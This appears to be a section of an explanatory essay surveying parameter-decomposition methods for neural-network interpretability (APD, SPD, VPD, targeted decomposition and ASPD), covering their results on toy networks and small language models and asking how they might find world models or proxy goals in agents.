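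Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks for which they had a good idea of the right answer. One network compresses five features into two dimensions. Standard matrix factorisation could split its 2 × 5 weight matrix into at most two components, but APD found five, one per feature. These components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. In the network with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also contained part of a second function. The results were similar but less clean when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers.

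APD is impractical for larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would require storing 280 billion numbers. Researchers also have to choose k without knowing how many components an input needs, and the results are sensitive to that choice. Finally, gradient attributions only approximate what would happen if a component were missing.

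### Learning which pieces an input needs

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed all three problems with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to store, while a full matrix takes about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so SPD can still separate features in superposition.

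SPD replaces attributions and the fixed k with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. An importance of 0 means that we should be able to remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output, and an importance of 1 means that we can't remove any of it. A small network for each subcomponent learns to predict g. At each training step, the method does the following:

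1. Predict the causal importance of every subcomponent on the current input.
2. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1.
3. Run the network with the masked weights and compare its output with the original.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictions of g together to reduce the losses.

In the two-piece example, the sum piece should have an importance of 1 on the input (1, 1), and the difference piece 0. If the predicted importance of the sum piece were only 0.5, its mask could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and the output anywhere from (2, 2) to (4, 4). Training would raise the prediction to reduce this error. Too high a prediction for the difference piece would still give the right output, so SPD needs a separate penalty that pushes every importance towards 0. Its other losses are the faithfulness loss and two reconstruction losses, one with all layers masked and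 a less noisy one with a single layer masked at a time. It doesn't need a simplicity loss, because every subcomponent already has rank one.

Random masks also reveal pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose we add a third piece to the example and a fourth that is its exact negative. The four pieces still sum to the trained weights, and removing the extra two together changes nothing, so a method that always removed all the unimportant pieces together would not detect them. Random masks usually shrink the two extra pieces by different amounts, so the pieces no longer cancel and the output changes.

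On the network with five features in two dimensions, SPD recovered the directions almost perfectly, with lengths within 1% of the correct values on average. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an extra matrix that passes the two hidden values on unchanged. SPD used two subcomponents for this matrix and five for the features, as expected, even though it had 20 available for each matrix. APD failed on the modified network.

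APD and SPD gave different decompositions of the network that computes 100 functions. APD split the network's output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that act together as one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't known beforehand which answer to expect, but they think APD went wrong because of a badly chosen k. When they made the penalty on importance too strong, SPD also split the matrix into roughly one piece per function, though its reconstruction got worse. So even on a toy network, a decomposition can look neat because of the method's settings.

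In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers by letting the predicted importance of a subcomponent depend on the surrounding text. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

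### Searching for harmful masks

Random masks rarely find a damaging combination if only a few exist. Suppose 20 subcomponents have an importance of 0, and the output changes only if ten particular ones are off and the other ten are on. If each is switched on or off at random, this combination comes up about once in a million attempts. SPD could therefore label all 20 as unimportant even though they aren't safe to remove.

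To deal with this, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. VPD uses random masks but also searches for masks that cause large errors. The search starts with some permitted masks and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most increases the error, keeping each mask between g and 1. Training then changes the subcomponents and the predictions of g so that even these masks cause little error.

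VPD also addresses a weakness in SPD's definition of simplicity. A subcomponent of rank one can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its input is strongly positive and another when strongly negative. VPD adds a loss that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs that need a subcomponent, so this loss is lower for two specialised subcomponents than for one that does both jobs. The remaining losses penalise importance and any difference between the trained weights and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD keeps this difference as a separate component, so that all the components together always sum exactly to the trained weights, but treats it as unimportant on every input.

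Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the word embeddings. They divided 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which the decomposition used 9,972. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%, at each position in a text. In a series of runs, they increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Methods that decompose activations, by contrast, kept finding more and narrower features as the number of available features increased.

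The subcomponents reproduced much but not all of the model's behaviour. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71 on new text. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents and no leftover difference, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training computation, so the 205 subcomponents per position account for its more basic abilities better than for what it learned later.

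The adversarial results are a more serious limitation. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful masks over different numbers of steps and measured the KL divergence between the masked and original models' predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. For scale, the last column shows the probability that a masked model with this divergence would give to a token the original was certain of.

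| Search steps | KL divergence | Probability of the original's token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.26 | about 1 in 90 billion |
| 320 | 40.22 | practically 0 |

A long enough search can destroy the model's predictions by changing only subcomponents that VPD has labelled as partly or wholly unimportant. This may happen even if each one matters very little, because there are almost 10,000 of them on a typical input. If each could shift a token's score by 0.01, a search that pushed the score in the same direction with all of them could shift it by nearly 100. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. But a low importance score doesn't show that engineers can safely remove a subcomponent in every combination with others.

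The decomposition revealed computations that would be hard to see by examining neurons or attention heads individually. In the model's second layer, one pair of subcomponents, spread across several attention heads, directs attention to recent words. Removing the pair's contribution greatly reduced attention to those words in every head that had attended to them.

### Decomposing part of a model's behaviour

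VPD takes a great deal of computation even for a small model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation by decomposing only what the model needs for chosen inputs. The rest of each matrix goes into a catch-all component. On the chosen inputs, the method searches for ways of removing the catch-all that damage the output, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on.

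The targeted method uses ordinary text to control side effects. A decomposition based on only a few prompts can produce subcomponents that work on those prompts but have arbitrary effects elsewhere. Vigouroux and Sharkey demonstrated this on a 12-layer model with the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Subcomponents found from the prompts alone reproduced the completions, but removing them disrupted the model on other text. With the targeted method, removing the subcomponents for either completion erased that completion and left other predictions almost unchanged.

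Each rank-one subcomponent has one reading direction and one writing direction, so the researchers could also rewire subcomponents specific to "numpy" and "pandas" by swapping their writing directions and adjusting their sizes. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with little effect on most other text. This is stronger evidence than accurate reconstruction because the method doesn't train the subcomponents to work when rewired, although short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit.

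In a larger test, Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS, but at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

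The CSS submodel is sufficient for much of one job, but it isn't a module in the functional sense because many of its subcomponents also take part in other jobs. Removing all 1,638 would damage those jobs too. The researchers made the model worse at CSS without affecting other languages by removing only subcomponents that are rarely active elsewhere, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

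It is also unclear how much a decomposition reflects the network and how much it reflects the run that produced it. Vigouroux and Sharkey cite a comparison of two full decompositions of the four-layer model from different random starting points. When subcomponents were matched with their closest counterparts, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. The targeted decompositions for the Python prompts were much more similar to each other, especially in what the subcomponents read. But if a model does the same job in two ways, the method might find one and leave the other in the catch-all.

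### Tying components to activations

VPD learns mostly from the model's final output, which is a weak signal about a matrix many layers earlier. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposes a variant called ASPD that trains the components of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output. ASPD simultaneously learns a set of activation features and pairs each one with a component, which is on exactly when its feature is active.

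Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one matrix in each of three language models, the largest being the eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four examples that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Qwen's components, it succeeded 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as specific as random deletions, while VPD's were no more specific than random deletions. A simpler method in the same study scored 60% on the odd-one-out test, but its edits were less specific than ASPD's.

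The drawback of this gain in scale is that ASPD's components needn't be pieces of the matrix they decompose. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the components sum to the trained weights, as well as the losses that test removing components in different combinations, because these had mixed or negative effects on their measures. The components therefore imitate what the matrix does to typical activations. This matters for safety because an imitation that is accurate on ordinary inputs may be wrong in a new setting.

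### From components to a world model or a utility

The papers on these methods report results on toy networks and language models, but not on reinforcement-learning agents or planners. In principle, it would be straightforward to apply them to an agent by replacing next-token probabilities with action probabilities. It would be harder to justify calling a component a world model or a utility component.

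A component with high causal importance would still have to pass the same editing tests as any other candidate part, because the warehouse agent also needs the weights that process its camera images. Changing one aisle in a suspected world model should change the agent's predictions and its routes on every task, while editing a suspected utility component should change which door the agent prefers but not what it predicts. The swap of "np" and "pd" is a good model for these tests because the researchers predicted a specific new behaviour instead of just observing damage.

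The choice of inputs could easily hide a proxy goal. Suppose a utility component scores only beeps, with a weight of 1 for a beep and 0 for a delivery, and beeps and deliveries always occur together in training. We can leave the weights (1, 0) as one piece or split them into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). On the training inputs, the second piece of the split always gives zero, so either decomposition needs just one active piece. A researcher who got the split would see one component that values beeps and deliveries equally and another that never seems to matter. If the inputs include a beep without a delivery, the split needs both pieces, so the single piece is better. A decomposition, like a probe, can therefore reveal the proxy reliably only if its data include such cases.

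Each subcomponent is also far too small to be a whole world model. In a toy network that Christensen and Smith studied, one matrix needed 11 subcomponents to carry the identity of one token out of 128. The obvious way to form larger modules is to group subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method that searches for the grouping with the shortest description. Listing two subcomponents as one item shortens the description if they are always active together, but not if they are often active separately. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the method, because most subcomponents were understandable without it.

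Grouping by shared use could fail on a planner, because its world model and utility component would be active together in every decision and might end up in one group. To separate them, we could include situations that require only one of them, as in the ablation tests, or group components by how they are connected. Cao and colleagues score the connection between two components by how closely the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads, and by how strongly both are active on the same inputs. In the two-piece example, a later component that reads the direction (1, 1) would receive a signal from the sum piece but none from the difference piece.

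These scores define a graph of the network's components, which researchers could divide into clusters and then test by ablation. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small this way and recovered much of the known circuit for completing sentences with the right name, including connections between its attention heads. The graph depends on the decomposition, so a different set of components could give different clusters.

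Researchers could look for reuse by decomposing the warehouse agent once for deliveries, once for stock counts, and once for both together. Vigouroux and Sharkey did this with their two Python prompts on the four-layer model. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 32 had a strong match in both separate decompositions, 37 in only one, and eight in neither. As with weight masks, overlap alone wouldn't show that the agent's two tasks share a map.

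The Sokoban agent would be a good first test of weight decomposition, because researchers have already traced much of its planning by hand. They found that the same kernels both encode how boxes move and extend the planned routes, so a decomposition that cleanly separated a world model from a search process would probably be wrong.
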